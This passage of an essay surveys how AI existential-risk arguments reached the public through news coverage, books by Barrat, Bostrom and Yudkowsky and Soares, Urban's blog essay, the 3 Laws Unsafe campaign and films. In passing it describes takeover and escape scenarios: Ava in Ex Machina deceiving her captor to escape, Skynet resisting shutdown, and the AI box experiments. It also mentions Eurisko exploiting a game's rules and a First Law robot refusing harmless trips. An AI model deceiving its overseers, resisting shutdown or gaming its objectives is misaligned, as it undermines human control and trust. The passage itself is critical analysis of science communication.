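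Wooldridge was right that reporters often left researchers out, but "completely" was too strong. Russell had co-written the first of the famous warnings, and Wooldridge himself had signed the January letter. Editors could also find researchers when they had time. Siegel (2015), in *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat?*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* discussion that May in which two of the three participants, from IBM and the University of Padua, worked in AI.

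Barbara Grosz of Harvard had a more practical explanation. Journalists look for exciting stories because they want people to read their articles, and professors' habit of explaining the technical details doesn't help them. She thought AI societies should train their members to talk to the press and that researchers should avoid exaggerating the risks or the benefits.

Kambhampati's statement for the panel, *Don't think of a Killer Robot* (2015), takes its title from the fact that telling people not to think of something makes them think of it. He complained that the press had gone from calling AI a disappointment to announcing that it would take over. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, had watched such swings for half a century. In *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event* (2015), she recalled people saying that AI was impossible, that it was a joke, and that it would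 destroy the human race.

Kambhampati thought researchers were partly to blame, because some of them had released the autonomous weapons letter at the conference and the coverage had been about that. He wanted them to emphasise the benefits of AI "rather than dwell merely on the possible safety and security issues". He chose "Human-Aware AI" as the theme for the following year's conference.

This would have made the news more cheerful, but not necessarily more accurate. A story about helpful robots wouldn't have corrected anyone who thought the danger came from hatred. Grosz's advice was better because it applied to exaggerated benefits too.

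### Russell's replies

Andrew Ng gave the most memorable version of the researchers' complaint in 2015, when he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Many researchers were openly trying to build AGI, so it was fair to ask what they would do if they succeeded. Ng's objection to worrying about AI "turning evil" also applies to the version of the argument in the headlines, but not to the diamond machine.

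In the agenda, Russell and colleagues answered confident sceptics with two examples of scientists who had been wrong. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956, Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". These examples are hand-picked, and somebody could make an equally long list of technologies that experts correctly dismissed. They do show that an eminent scientist's confidence is not proof, which was all Russell and colleagues needed to justify some research.

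They also rejected critics' label of "anti-AI" for the agenda. They thought AI researchers had a duty to make sure their work had good effects. In Eaton and colleagues' collection, Russell added that scientific societies can and often do take positions on policy, and mentioned the molecular biologists who restricted their own experiments on genetically modified organisms in 1975. He argued that a society could still be to blame if it stayed neutral, because "inaction is a form of action", and that governments may regulate researchers who fail to regulate themselves.

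Russell and Wooldridge both wanted professional societies to speak in public, despite their argument over headlines. Wooldridge wanted the societies to correct exaggerated claims about what AI could do, while Russell also wanted them to consider what researchers ought to build.

Some critics thought the fear of AI repeated an earlier scare about computers. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) collects newspaper reactions to the first computers from the late 1940s and early 1950s. Reporters warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and turn people into "degenerate serfs". One article imagined humans going extinct as "victims of their own brain products". When engineers exhibited a trial version of a computer that Turing had designed, the press called it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The machine was not capable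 of any of this, and the Oxford piece argues that planning for dangerous AI is as premature now as it was then.

The comparison shows that newspapers will print this story whether or not the machines are dangerous. Frightening headlines are therefore poor evidence of danger. But machines had changed a great deal since the 1940s, so earlier false alarms were not good evidence that newer machines were safe. The article found no reason to doubt Turing's estimate that a computer would need at least 100 years to pass his test of thinking, but less than five years after it was published, millions of people were holding conversations with ChatGPT.

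The article also quotes the warning by Hawking, Russell and their co-authors that creating AI might be "the last" thing people ever do. Its writer was trying to correct exaggerated fears but left out the condition that followed, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", much as the reporters of January 2015 did.

### Was the press alarmist about AI?

The stories about the letter were often alarmist, but they were a small part of what newspapers printed about AI. In Fast and Horvitz's sample from the *New York Times*, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by at least two to one. In 2020, Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal used software to measure the tone of news about AI and concluded that their results did not support the claim that the media were biased against AI.

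Studies of tone can test Kambhampati's view that the coverage was too negative, but not Sofge's view that it was false. Sentiment analysis usually scores words or sentences as positive or negative. It might well rate CNET's headline as positive, since "experts" and "protect" are pleasant words, and the BBC's "pledge" is no worse. The scores wouldn't show that the BBC had reversed the request for research. An average over thousands of articles also hides a few very frightening ones, which people may remember longer than reports about voice recognition.

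The researchers feared that talk of extinction would distract people from nearer problems, as Selman and Krakovna complained to Sofge. But Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich later found that stories about existential risk do not distract people from AI's immediate harms, according to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). The result may not hold for 2015, when few people had used an AI system that could write a convincing lie or do part of their job.

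## What did books and long essays achieve?

News reports of FLI's letter left out most of the researchers' reasons, but by January 2015 readers could find them in three books and a long blog essay, each of which explained the danger differently. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention* in October 2013. Stuart Armstrong of FHI published *Smarter Than Us*, a short e-book commissioned by MIRI, in early 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July, and in January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban posted a two-part illustrated essay on Wait But Why.

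| Author | Publisher | Intended reader | Method | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat | Thomas Dunne Books | General public | Interviews and an imagined disaster | Reviews in national newspapers and magazines |
| Armstrong | MIRI | Newcomers with an hour to spare | A short parable and plain argument | Few reviews |
| Bostrom | Oxford University Press | People like his younger self | Analytic philosophy | Bestseller; an unsourced claim of 130,000 copies |
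| Urban | His own blog | Curious people online | Cartoons, jokes and a story | Probably the largest of the four, but no reliable count |

### Interviews, a parable and cartoons

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* opens with the "Busy Child", an imagined AI that improves itself on a supercomputer and looks for a way out. It then follows Barrat as he travels to interview people who were building AI or worrying about it. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, reviewed the book on Scientific American's blog network. He liked the clear prose and thought Barrat had made the people in the field seem human, but he counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about the danger. Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI.

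The psychologist Gary Marcus was more independent. He wrote in a *New Yorker* article, which the Oxford Martin School republished, that Barrat had made a strong case for being "at least a little worried". He objected mainly to Omohundro's claim that a clever enough chess robot might want to build a spaceship to get more resources. Marcus called this a "glib presumption", because chess machines such as Deep Blue had shown no interest in acquiring anything.

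Deep Blue is a poor test because it had no information about the world beyond the chessboard, so it could not have planned to acquire steel even if that would have helped it win. Marcus then allowed that machines might become dangerous if their goals changed as they got smarter. But Omohundro's robot keeps the same goal and finds better ways to pursue it. Marcus was well informed and took the book seriously, yet he still gave readers a different argument from the one Barrat had borrowed.

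The advertising for Barrat's *Our Final Invention* didn't help. In its description, the publisher wrote that AI would have "survival drives much like our own", which is the human comparison Bostrom had objected to in Omohundro's work. Several of the people who praised the book on the same page, including Jaan Tallinn, Huw Price and Muehlhauser, were in the small circle that already believed in the risk.

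In a review of Barrat's *Our Final Invention* on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter (2014) found the book slightly better organised than Yudkowsky's writing but less rigorous. He complained that Barrat was not curious enough about why so many AI experts disagreed, and predicted that the book would change few minds among people who already had an opinion. Another review with the same title quotes Barrat's view that experts who never questioned AI's safety were "suffering from delusions", which supports Peter's complaint. Hanson and Bengio had reasons for their doubts, and the book's readers needed to hear them.

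Armstrong wrote the closest thing to the pamphlet that a LessWrong reader had asked MIRI for in 2013. He opened the book with a Terminator sent to destroy an AI that is only a computer program, and used the contest to argue that intelligence is more dangerous than muscle. He was also good at short examples. Brundage quotes him as saying that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". The AI in this example follows its instructions, unlike the robots in most news stories. But MIRI had little means of promoting a book to people who didn't already follow its work, and no major newspaper seems to have reviewed it.

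Urban easily reached many people with no previous interest in AI, because his readers came for funny explanations of difficult subjects, illustrated with stick figures. His main story concerns Turry, a machine that a small company builds to write friendly notes in convincing handwriting. To help it improve, the engineers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry goes on to fill space with handwritten notes.

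Urban's story is a version of the paperclip maximiser, told from the engineers' point of view so that each decision seems reasonable when they make it. Musk recommended the essay on Twitter. Muehlhauser thought it was probably among the most-read introductions to superintelligence since Kurzweil's 2005 book. He generally agreed with it, but published a list of details he thought needed correcting. Urban relied on Kurzweil for much of his account of accelerating progress, which is one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk.

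### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom first planned a book about all kinds of existential risk. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile, Khatchadourian (2015) describes how the chapter on AI grew until Bostrom moved it to a separate file. Few of the ideas in the finished book were new. Khatchadourian thought its contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed at the margins of academic life.

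The book opens with a fable, which the publisher's blog ran as an extract called *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014). Some sparrows decide that life would be easier if they had an owl to help build their nests and look after their old and young. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle suggests that they first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find that taming is difficult to study without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the ending open and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

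The fable explains well why safety research should start early and why that is hard to do. It explains the danger less well, because everybody knows that owls eat small birds. An AI has no such appetite and becomes dangerous because of a goal that somebody gave it.

One member of an online *Superintelligence reading group* first praised the fable as a clean introduction to AI risk, even for people who had read nothing on the subject, and then tested it by giving it to a number of acquaintances, along with the book's title. Most came nowhere near the intended message and were much more likely to think the fable was about the futility of bending nature to human whims. These were one person's acquaintances, and nobody recorded how many there were, but the result is a reason to doubt that readers will understand a good story without explanation.

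According to Brundage, the rest of the book has three parts, in which Bostrom considers how superintelligence might arise, why it would probably go badly by default, and what people could do. He compares AI with other routes, such as copying human brains in software, genetic enhancement and linking brains to computers, and judges AI the most plausible. Software has large advantages over brains, because people can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.

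Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's point that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein seems enormous to people, although their brains are nearly identical. A machine that slowly reaches the village idiot's level might therefore pass Einstein soon afterwards, before anyone becomes alarmed.

How soon depends on a simple formula. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve):

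rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose a system's ability starts at 100 and its makers' efforts add 10 points a year. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its ability. If recalcitrance stays the same, each year's gain is now 10% of the current level, and the system goes from 100 to 110, 121 and about 133. But if recalcitrance grows as fast as the effort, the system keeps gaining 10 points a year, without explosive growth.

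The formula is useful because it shows where people disagree. In its terms, Bengio's suggestion that intelligence may run into a wall of complexity means that recalcitrance may rise steeply. Bostrom gives reasons to expect otherwise, but the formula could not settle the question because nobody had measured recalcitrance for a machine that could redesign itself.

Bostrom combines his orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses from 2012 only after this. Brundage cites page 107 for the orthogonality thesis. Anyone who stopped reading before then would have learned that AI might become powerful very quickly, but not why it might have a harmful goal. The newspapers had left out that explanation too.

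Bostrom uses real machines as examples where he can, such as Eurisko, a 1981 program that learned a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches. It won a national tournament with a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them there to absorb enemy fire. The organisers changed the rules, and the following year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Like the circuit that became a radio, Eurisko met its target in a way nobody had foreseen, though a game designer would see this as good play rather than a danger.

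The chapters on control best show the advantage of a book over a news story, because they have room for the objections a reader is likely to raise. Karnofsky had asked in 2012 why an AGI could not simply answer questions, as Google Maps suggests a route. Bostrom calls such a system an oracle, and doubts that it would be much safer, since it might have to act like an agent to find the answer. Khatchadourian gives the example of asking an oracle whether a DeLorean could be turned into a time machine, as in *Back to the Future*. To test its ideas, the oracle might get into a police computer and impound a DeLorean. The example is silly, but it shows how answering a question could lead a system to take harmful actions, which a quotation about the end of the human race does not.

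The last part of Bostrom's book, on society, disappointed even admirers. Brundage called the book by far the best work on superintelligence and thought it had refuted the view that people could go on ignoring the subject, but he found its discussion of policy abstract. Bostrom proposed that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage agreed, but pointed out that Bostrom gave little guidance on which technologies these were or how to do it. Bostrom also wanted AI projects to cooperate, but didn't explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another. Baum had made much the same complaint about Barrat's book. Readers convinced by either book had few specific policies to ask politicians for.

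### Why a difficult book sold

Bostrom did not write *Superintelligence* for the public. According to *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, he had no target audience in mind beyond an earlier version of himself. He wrote in the preface, which Chace quotes in *Book review*, that he had tried to write a book he would have enjoyed reading, and feared this could prove "a narrow demographic". Chace admired that passage but thought Bostrom too often chose an academic style, leaving words such as "percept" and "irenic" unexplained. The *Sunday Telegraph* called the book "a damn hard read", and booksellers now print that remark among the praise on their pages for it.

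The *New York Times* ranked Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seventeenth on its list of best-selling science books for August 2014, the month in which Musk recommended it on Twitter. Gates praised it the next year. These endorsements must have sold copies, but they don't fully explain why the book did so well, since Musk reportedly recommended Barrat's book too.

Bostrom, an Oxford professor with an Oxford publisher, was harder to dismiss than Barrat, a filmmaker. His book also benefited from appearing when AI was visibly improving. His dry style may have helped too. A critic at *Der Spiegel* found the text so sober and fearless that ideas familiar from films suddenly seemed plausible. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks, retired physicists and science fiction had traditionally occupied the subject, and that serious academics stayed away for fear of being confused with them. The book's endnotes,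 and his warning in it that many of his points were probably wrong, helped distinguish it from the work of cranks.

Wilks (2019), an AI researcher lecturing at Gresham College in London, still argued that science fiction had helped to revive the idea in Bostrom's book. He was partly right about the history, since Vinge wrote novels. But Bostrom dislikes science fiction, and the argument about goals has to be judged on its merits, wherever people first encountered it.

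### What AI researchers thought of it

Many prominent AI researchers thought Bostrom was wrong or too early. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous" to discuss such things because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". He agreed that the field would eventually have to face deep philosophical questions, but expected nothing remotely like true AI within ten years and wanted to see evidence. Jaron Lanier would not call it a debate. He thought people were using a story about the end of the world to cope with being human, as they do in religion.

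These are mostly objections to Bostrom's timing or his motives. A critic who accepts that AI will eventually match people still has to explain why it would then be safe. Russell, Bostrom's strongest supporter in the field, said that as far as he knew, nobody had shown that the problems in the book weren't real. Experts' predictions about timing were also unreliable. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least twenty years of research before a machine could describe what was in a picture. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw.

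Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) that Bostrom made a future machine almost omnipotent, as if intelligence were a single quantity that could grow without limit. He also denied that ethical behaviour was especially hard to build into a machine. He suggested choosing admirable people who are dead, so the machine can't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine could learn their views by reading about them.

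This is one of the better proposals from a critic, because it does not require programmers to write down the whole of ethics. A superintelligence would probably know what Gandhi would have thought, but its programmers would still have to make it act on that knowledge. They would have to specify "seriously disapproved of" as a goal, which looks even harder than specifying diamond. Davis's first objection is stronger. If a very intelligent machine could still lose to eight billion people who noticed what it was doing, its makers could survive some mistakes.

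MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) answered Ernest Davis's criticisms of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* point by point. An Effective Altruism Forum reader, replying in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, thought that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book and that Bostrom's side of the movement deserved more criticism of this quality. Davis could disagree with particular steps in the argument because Bostrom had written them down, and a newspaper quotation seems unlikely to have produced such an exchange.

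Geoffrey Hinton took a third position, apparently accepting much of the argument about AI risk while continuing his research. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, he told Bostrom that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was still doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

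### Influence on a few readers and on the public

The clearest sign of influence is funding. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of the $10 million that Musk gave for AI safety research in 2015 went to a new centre under Bostrom. That was about 13 times what MIRI had been trying to raise from its supporters two winters earlier. Also in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI, and that December he co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought the book important. Bostrom also spoke at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington.

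All this shows that powerful people read the book, or at least wanted others to read it, but not that it changed their beliefs, since Musk had publicly worried about AI before it came out. Even if the book did influence Altman and Musk, it isn't clear that Bostrom would have wanted them to respond by founding OpenAI.

The book also reached professionals with no connection to Silicon Valley. Allison Berke reviewed it for a US Air Force journal, together with Barrat's book and one by Kurzweil. She concluded that people need not imagine a doomsday scenario to see how hard it is to make digital tools safe and secure. Berke focused on the engineering problem and set aside the apocalyptic scenarios, as Dietterich and Horvitz did in an article the same decade.

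There is much less evidence about the effect on the public. Bostrom's author biography in *Deep Utopia* (2024) credits *Superintelligence* with sparking "a global conversation" about AI's future, and *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter about him, makes a similar claim for FHI as a whole. But Hawking and his co-authors had started the conversation in the newspapers two months before *Superintelligence* came out. The only sales figure in circulation, more than 130,000 copies, comes from a web page that promotes the book and gives no source.

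If the figure is right, and if we unrealistically assume that every buyer was an American adult who finished the book, roughly one in 1,900 of the about 245 million adults in the United States in 2014 would have read it. A poll of 1,005 people, such as Monmouth's, would on average have included fewer than one reader. A poll of that size could not have detected the book's effect on its readers, even if it had changed every reader's mind.

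A book can still reach people who never open it, through reviews, extracts and conversations. These spread the argument further but often distorted it. In September 2014, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, introduced *Superintelligence* as a book with detailed arguments "in support of your fears of Skynet". It linked to an extract in the online magazine *Slate*, which told readers in the headline that they should be terrified of superintelligent machines. Bostrom's extract was a careful discussion of the relation between intelligence and goals, but its headline was much like those on the news stories.

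Brundage saw the same thing among critics. Many opinion writers claimed to refute Musk and Gates by listing what AI could not yet do. They had not checked Bostrom's book, which accepted that highly intelligent machines might be decades away and argued that making them safe might take just as long.

Long magazine articles did better. In 2013 Marcus outlined Omohundro's argument for *New Yorker* readers, though he distorted it. Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of Bostrom covered goals, oracles and several serious critics. It also described Bostrom's vegetable smoothies, his fourteen office lamps and the ankle band with instructions for freezing his body after death, and some readers probably remember these details better than the arguments.

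The evidence of what ordinary readers took from these works is mostly anecdotal. In *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, John (2016) described himself as a layman on the edge of scientific knowledge about AI, and he had read Barrat closely enough to reply to him. But even he was writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded. Terence Eden, a British technologist, read *Superintelligence* late. In *Book Review*, Eden (2026) wrote that if he had a time machine he would go back and give everybody a copy. He was sure that the book was about "true" AI and had nothing to do with the chatbots of 2026, which he despised. Hardly any of the book's first critics expected a reader to learn the argument and yet not apply it to any existing machine, as Eden did.

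### A bestseller in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares tried again in September 2025, when they could point to far more capable machines. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is shorter and plainer than *Superintelligence*, and came from a large commercial publisher. It starts with how companies make AI. Engineers don't write a modern system's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't tell from those numbers what it is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly want something other than what people want, and would beat them as surely as a chess program does, even though nobody can predict its moves.

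*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, also gave readers something to ask for, which Brundage and Baum had found missing from the earlier books. The British publisher's page describes the demand as an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entered the *New York Times* lists for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-books. These are general lists, so this was a bigger commercial success than seventeenth place among science books, although rankings don't show how many copies were sold. Tim Urban helped promote the book, writing in a blurb on its page in the library app Libby that it might prove to be "the most important book of our time".

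Reviewers disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual, and Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that it failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. *Publishers Weekly* called it a frightening warning but noted that it included very few opposing views, the same fault Peter had found in Barrat's book. Clara Collier was more critical than most, although she was writing for *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. She found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky's earlier work but less coherent, and thought he and Soares never fully explained their premises.

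Making a demand created its own difficulty. Steven Levy of *Wired* doubted that AI would kill everyone, but thought the proposals for preventing it even less likely than the disaster. Gary Marcus, reviewing for the *Times Literary Supplement*, found the situation worrying, but not nearly as worrying as Yudkowsky and Soares suggested. He had said something very similar about Barrat twelve years earlier. Marcus was one of the best-informed readers of both books, and his view was about the same, although the books were very different and AI had since learned to write essays and computer programs.

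The reviews included more of the reasoning than the news stories of 2015. *The Listener*, a New Zealand magazine, contrasted the book with films in which people defeat a computer by giving it a paradox or teaching it to love. The title is also harder to distort when quoted than Hawking's sentence or Musk's demon metaphor, because it is short and includes a condition. *The Times* still dropped the condition when it headed its favourable review "AI — it's going to kill us all".

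Nobody seems to have measured how the book affected its readers' opinions. MIRI has impressions of its effect on strangers and members of Congress, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of a year of news about AI. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk covered people who had chosen to attend. By late 2026 no government had ordered the halt that the book calls for.

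## What did films and fiction achieve?

A film could reach millions of people who would not have sought out a book about superintelligence. In 2004 the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, tried to reach that audience through *I, Robot*, a 20th Century Fox action film starring Will Smith that borrowed its title and its robots' rules from the writer Isaac Asimov. On 15 July, the day before the film opened, the Institute announced a website called "3 Laws Unsafe".

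### The 3 Laws Unsafe campaign

Asimov invented the Three Laws of Robotics in the 1940s as a plot device. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires a robot to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

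*Asimov Laws* (2004), an entry from the website Accelerating Future that a blogger reposted that May, calls Asimov's laws far too simple and too open to interpretation. "Harm" and "human being" seem like simple ideas because people already understand them, but most of the work for a programmer would be defining them for a machine. The entry also objects that the laws treat an AI like a hostile person who needs restraining, when its makers could try to give it good goals from the start.

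Even if a robot understood every word of Asimov's laws, their order would still cause problems. Michael Ames argued in "One Law To Rule Them All" that a robot that fully carried out the First Law would turn humanity into "a clutch of coddled infants". Suppose a woman tells her robot to drive her to the beach, and the robot estimates a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash. The First Law always outranks an order, however small the danger, so the robot would have to refuse to drive her and also stop her from walking there.

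One defender of Asimov replied that locking people up also harms them, so a sensible robot would weigh one harm against the other. But then somebody has to decide how much risk a woman's day at the beach is worth. A robot that counts the loss of her day as a millionth of a death will drive her there, because the risk is smaller than that, but one that counts it as a hundred-millionth will lock the door. The three laws don't specify this number. Another fan pointed out that in Asimov's stories the laws are only rough English versions of equations in the robots' brains, which means his fictional engineers had already solved the problem that real researchers did not know how to start on.

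The Institute had been planning the campaign since at least May, when it asked for volunteers and said it hoped to continue "the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws", according to a blog's copy of the plan, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004). The finished site was to have articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. The director's announcement on the SL4 mailing list, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" and contrasted them with the Institute's own research on "creating a mind that is humane in nature". It did not mention human extinction or give any reason why the laws would fail, so readers had to visit the site for the argument.

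On the day of the film's release, Emerson (2004) told readers of the blog Boing Boing about the campaign and sent a nearly identical message to Slashdot under the user name tyleremerson. Slashdot's editors published it above a reader's review of the film. The post, tyleremerson and Carr's *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, attracted 639 comments, many about Will Smith, the soundtrack and whether Hollywood had ruined the book.

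Several of the commenters who did discuss safety thought the campaign's point was already in Asimov, who wrote dozens of stories about how the laws go wrong. Some had better objections of their own. One said that programmers who couldn't prevent simple errors in ordinary software were unlikely to make three very general rules foolproof. Another imagined a bug that multiplied the rule against harming people by a negative number, so that the robot tried to kill as many people as it could. Somebody who had worked for a maker of industrial robots said that people were so prone to giving orders that would wreck the machine that in practice the Third Law had to come before the Second.

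The campaign also asked supporters to print a flyer and hand it out at cinemas, and predicted that if hundreds of people did so, awareness of AI ethics "should increase significantly". The flyer was the only part of the campaign aimed directly at ordinary filmgoers. The mailing list, Boing Boing and Slashdot mostly reached the people who least needed the campaign, those with a strong interest in technology.

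There is little evidence that 3 Laws Unsafe had any lasting effect. A user called Ontoplankton recommended the site on a physics forum and asked for opinions. Five years later, two engineers mentioned the campaign in *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) as an attempt to counter public expectations of robots. They thought entertainment had fixed the Three Laws so firmly in people's minds that the media still used them to discuss real machines, which suggests that the campaign had not changed this. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has entries for the Institute's first Wikipedia page and for a conference it sponsored in August 2004, but none for the campaign.

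Murphy and Woods objected instead that the laws make the robot responsible for safety. A robot in 2009 could not reliably recognise a human, let alone judge what might harm one, and its owner or manufacturer would be legally liable anyway. They proposed that people should not deploy a robot unless the whole system of robot and operators met the highest legal and professional standards. This is good advice for a hospital robot, but it does not help with a machine that has reasons to resist its operators, which was the case the Institute cared about.

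Oddly, *I, Robot* itself illustrated part of the campaign's argument. On Slashdot, one commenter suggested that more intelligent robots would be safer because they could foresee more dangers. Another answered that Asimov's cleverest robots tended to start putting humanity as a whole ahead of individual people. This is how the film's disaster happens. VIKI, the central computer of the company that makes the robots, concludes that people are a danger to themselves and orders the robots to take control for humanity's protection and kill anyone who gets in the way. VIKI hates nobody and believes it is obeying the First Law. An audience that had just watched this was ready for an explanation of badly specified goals, which a flyer could have given in two sentences.

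A viewer could easily draw a different lesson from the rest of the film, that robots become safe when they learn to feel. The hero's ally, Sonny, is a robot who has feelings and can choose to disobey the laws, and he helps to defeat VIKI because he finds its plan heartless.

### Four films and the argument

Most people learned about dangerous AI from films like this one. The table compares four of them with Omohundro and Bostrom's argument.

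| | Why it is dangerous | Is it conscious? | Does it need a body? | Can people win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' argument | A badly specified goal, with survival as a means to it | Makes no difference | No | Probably not, once it is far more capable than they are |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel | It defends itself against people who might shut it down | It becomes "self-aware" | No, but its robots do the killing on screen | Yes, after a long war |
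| *I, Robot* (2004) | It takes a rule to protect people too far | Unclear for VIKI, yes for Sonny | No, but it needs an army of robots | Yes, in one night |
| *Ex Machina* (2015) | It wants to get out | The film's main question | Yes, and an attractive one | No |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | It decides that peace requires getting rid of people | Yes, with a temper | No, but it keeps building better ones | Yes, with superheroes |

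The films do best on motive. In the first Terminator film, a soldier from the future explains that the military computer network Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. This is close to Omohundro's chess robot, except that the films never mention a goal that Skynet's survival would serve, so its wish to live seems to arrive with self-awareness. A viewer learns to worry about machines that become self-aware, but would see nothing to fear in a machine that had only been told to win at chess.

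Two of the Avengers, Tony Stark and Bruce Banner, create Ultron to keep the peace so that they can retire. Within minutes of starting up, Ultron reads about human history on the internet and decides that people are the obstacle to peace. That scene is a fair summary of Bostrom's worry about goals. But Ultron then spends much of the film sneering at Stark and losing his temper when anybody compares the two of them, and by the end his hatred explains his behaviour better than his instructions do.

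Most of these stories centre on consciousness, which plays no part in the argument for existential risk from AI. Film-makers have an obvious reason to include it, since a character without an inner life is hard to write and even harder to act. This emphasis affects what even attentive viewers remember. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) treats films including *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* as cautionary tales. Its summary of the issues they raise covers artificial consciousness, morality and what creators owe to their creations, but not badly specified goals.

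Robot bodies matter less to the films' plots than to their imagery. Skynet does its greatest damage without any robots, by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back. Ultron escapes over the internet and could in principle have stayed there, but the film needs a physical opponent for its heroes to fight. People remember a metal skeleton with red eyes, and editors chose that picture for their stories about the 2015 open letter.

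The films also make human victory look likely. Skynet sends its killer back in time because it is losing the war. Films probably show humans winning for commercial reasons, since audiences will not pay to watch a superintelligence win quickly by a method no character understands. The heroes therefore keep beating the machines with guns, which the machines should have anticipated. A viewer who judged the odds from these films might accept that AI will turn on humanity and still not be very worried.

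### *Ex Machina* and its adviser

*Ex Machina* is the exception, because the machine gets away. Nathan, the head of a search engine company, invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to his remote house to test a robot called Ava. Caleb talks to her through a glass wall, comes to believe that she likes him, and helps her escape. She kills Nathan with another robot's help and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Nathan had told Caleb that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to get out.

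The plot of *Ex Machina* is very nearly one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI and talked volunteers into releasing him. The film also shows instrumental reasoning better than most. Ava is charming to Caleb for as long as she needs him. Once she can open the doors herself, she leaves without attacking him or gloating. The factory owners in the paperclip story likewise learn their machine's goal when it no longer needs them.

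Alex Garland, who wrote and directed the film, had been reading *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, a book about consciousness and the brain by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Shanahan advised him and commented on the script. Shanahan later gave the name "Garland test" to an idea in one of Nathan's speeches, that the real challenge is for a machine to convince people it is conscious even when they can see it is a robot. Shanahan also knew the argument about risk, and published a short book on the technological singularity in the same year as the film, but Garland had consulted him about consciousness, and the film's science is best on that subject.

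Expert advice therefore made the film more intelligent without bringing it much closer to the argument. Ava is a prisoner whose maker, Nathan, has destroyed earlier robots like her. Her wish to be free of him is very human, and a viewer can reasonably take her side. The film supports the view that people should not lock up and mistreat conscious beings at least as well as the view that a capable system may deceive its makers for the sake of almost any goal.

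People in the field liked *Ex Machina* all the same. In a LessWrong discussion from about the time of its release, one user wished for a psychological thriller about an AI in a box, to get audiences away from the Terminator, and another replied that *Ex Machina* was close to that. A third reported that MIRI's staff had seen it together and thought it "pretty good". The user who started the discussion was less impressed with that year's films as a whole, which also included *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and followed *Transcendence*. That user thought the films showed that people had heard of the danger but understood it barely better than "AI is 'The Terminator', right?"

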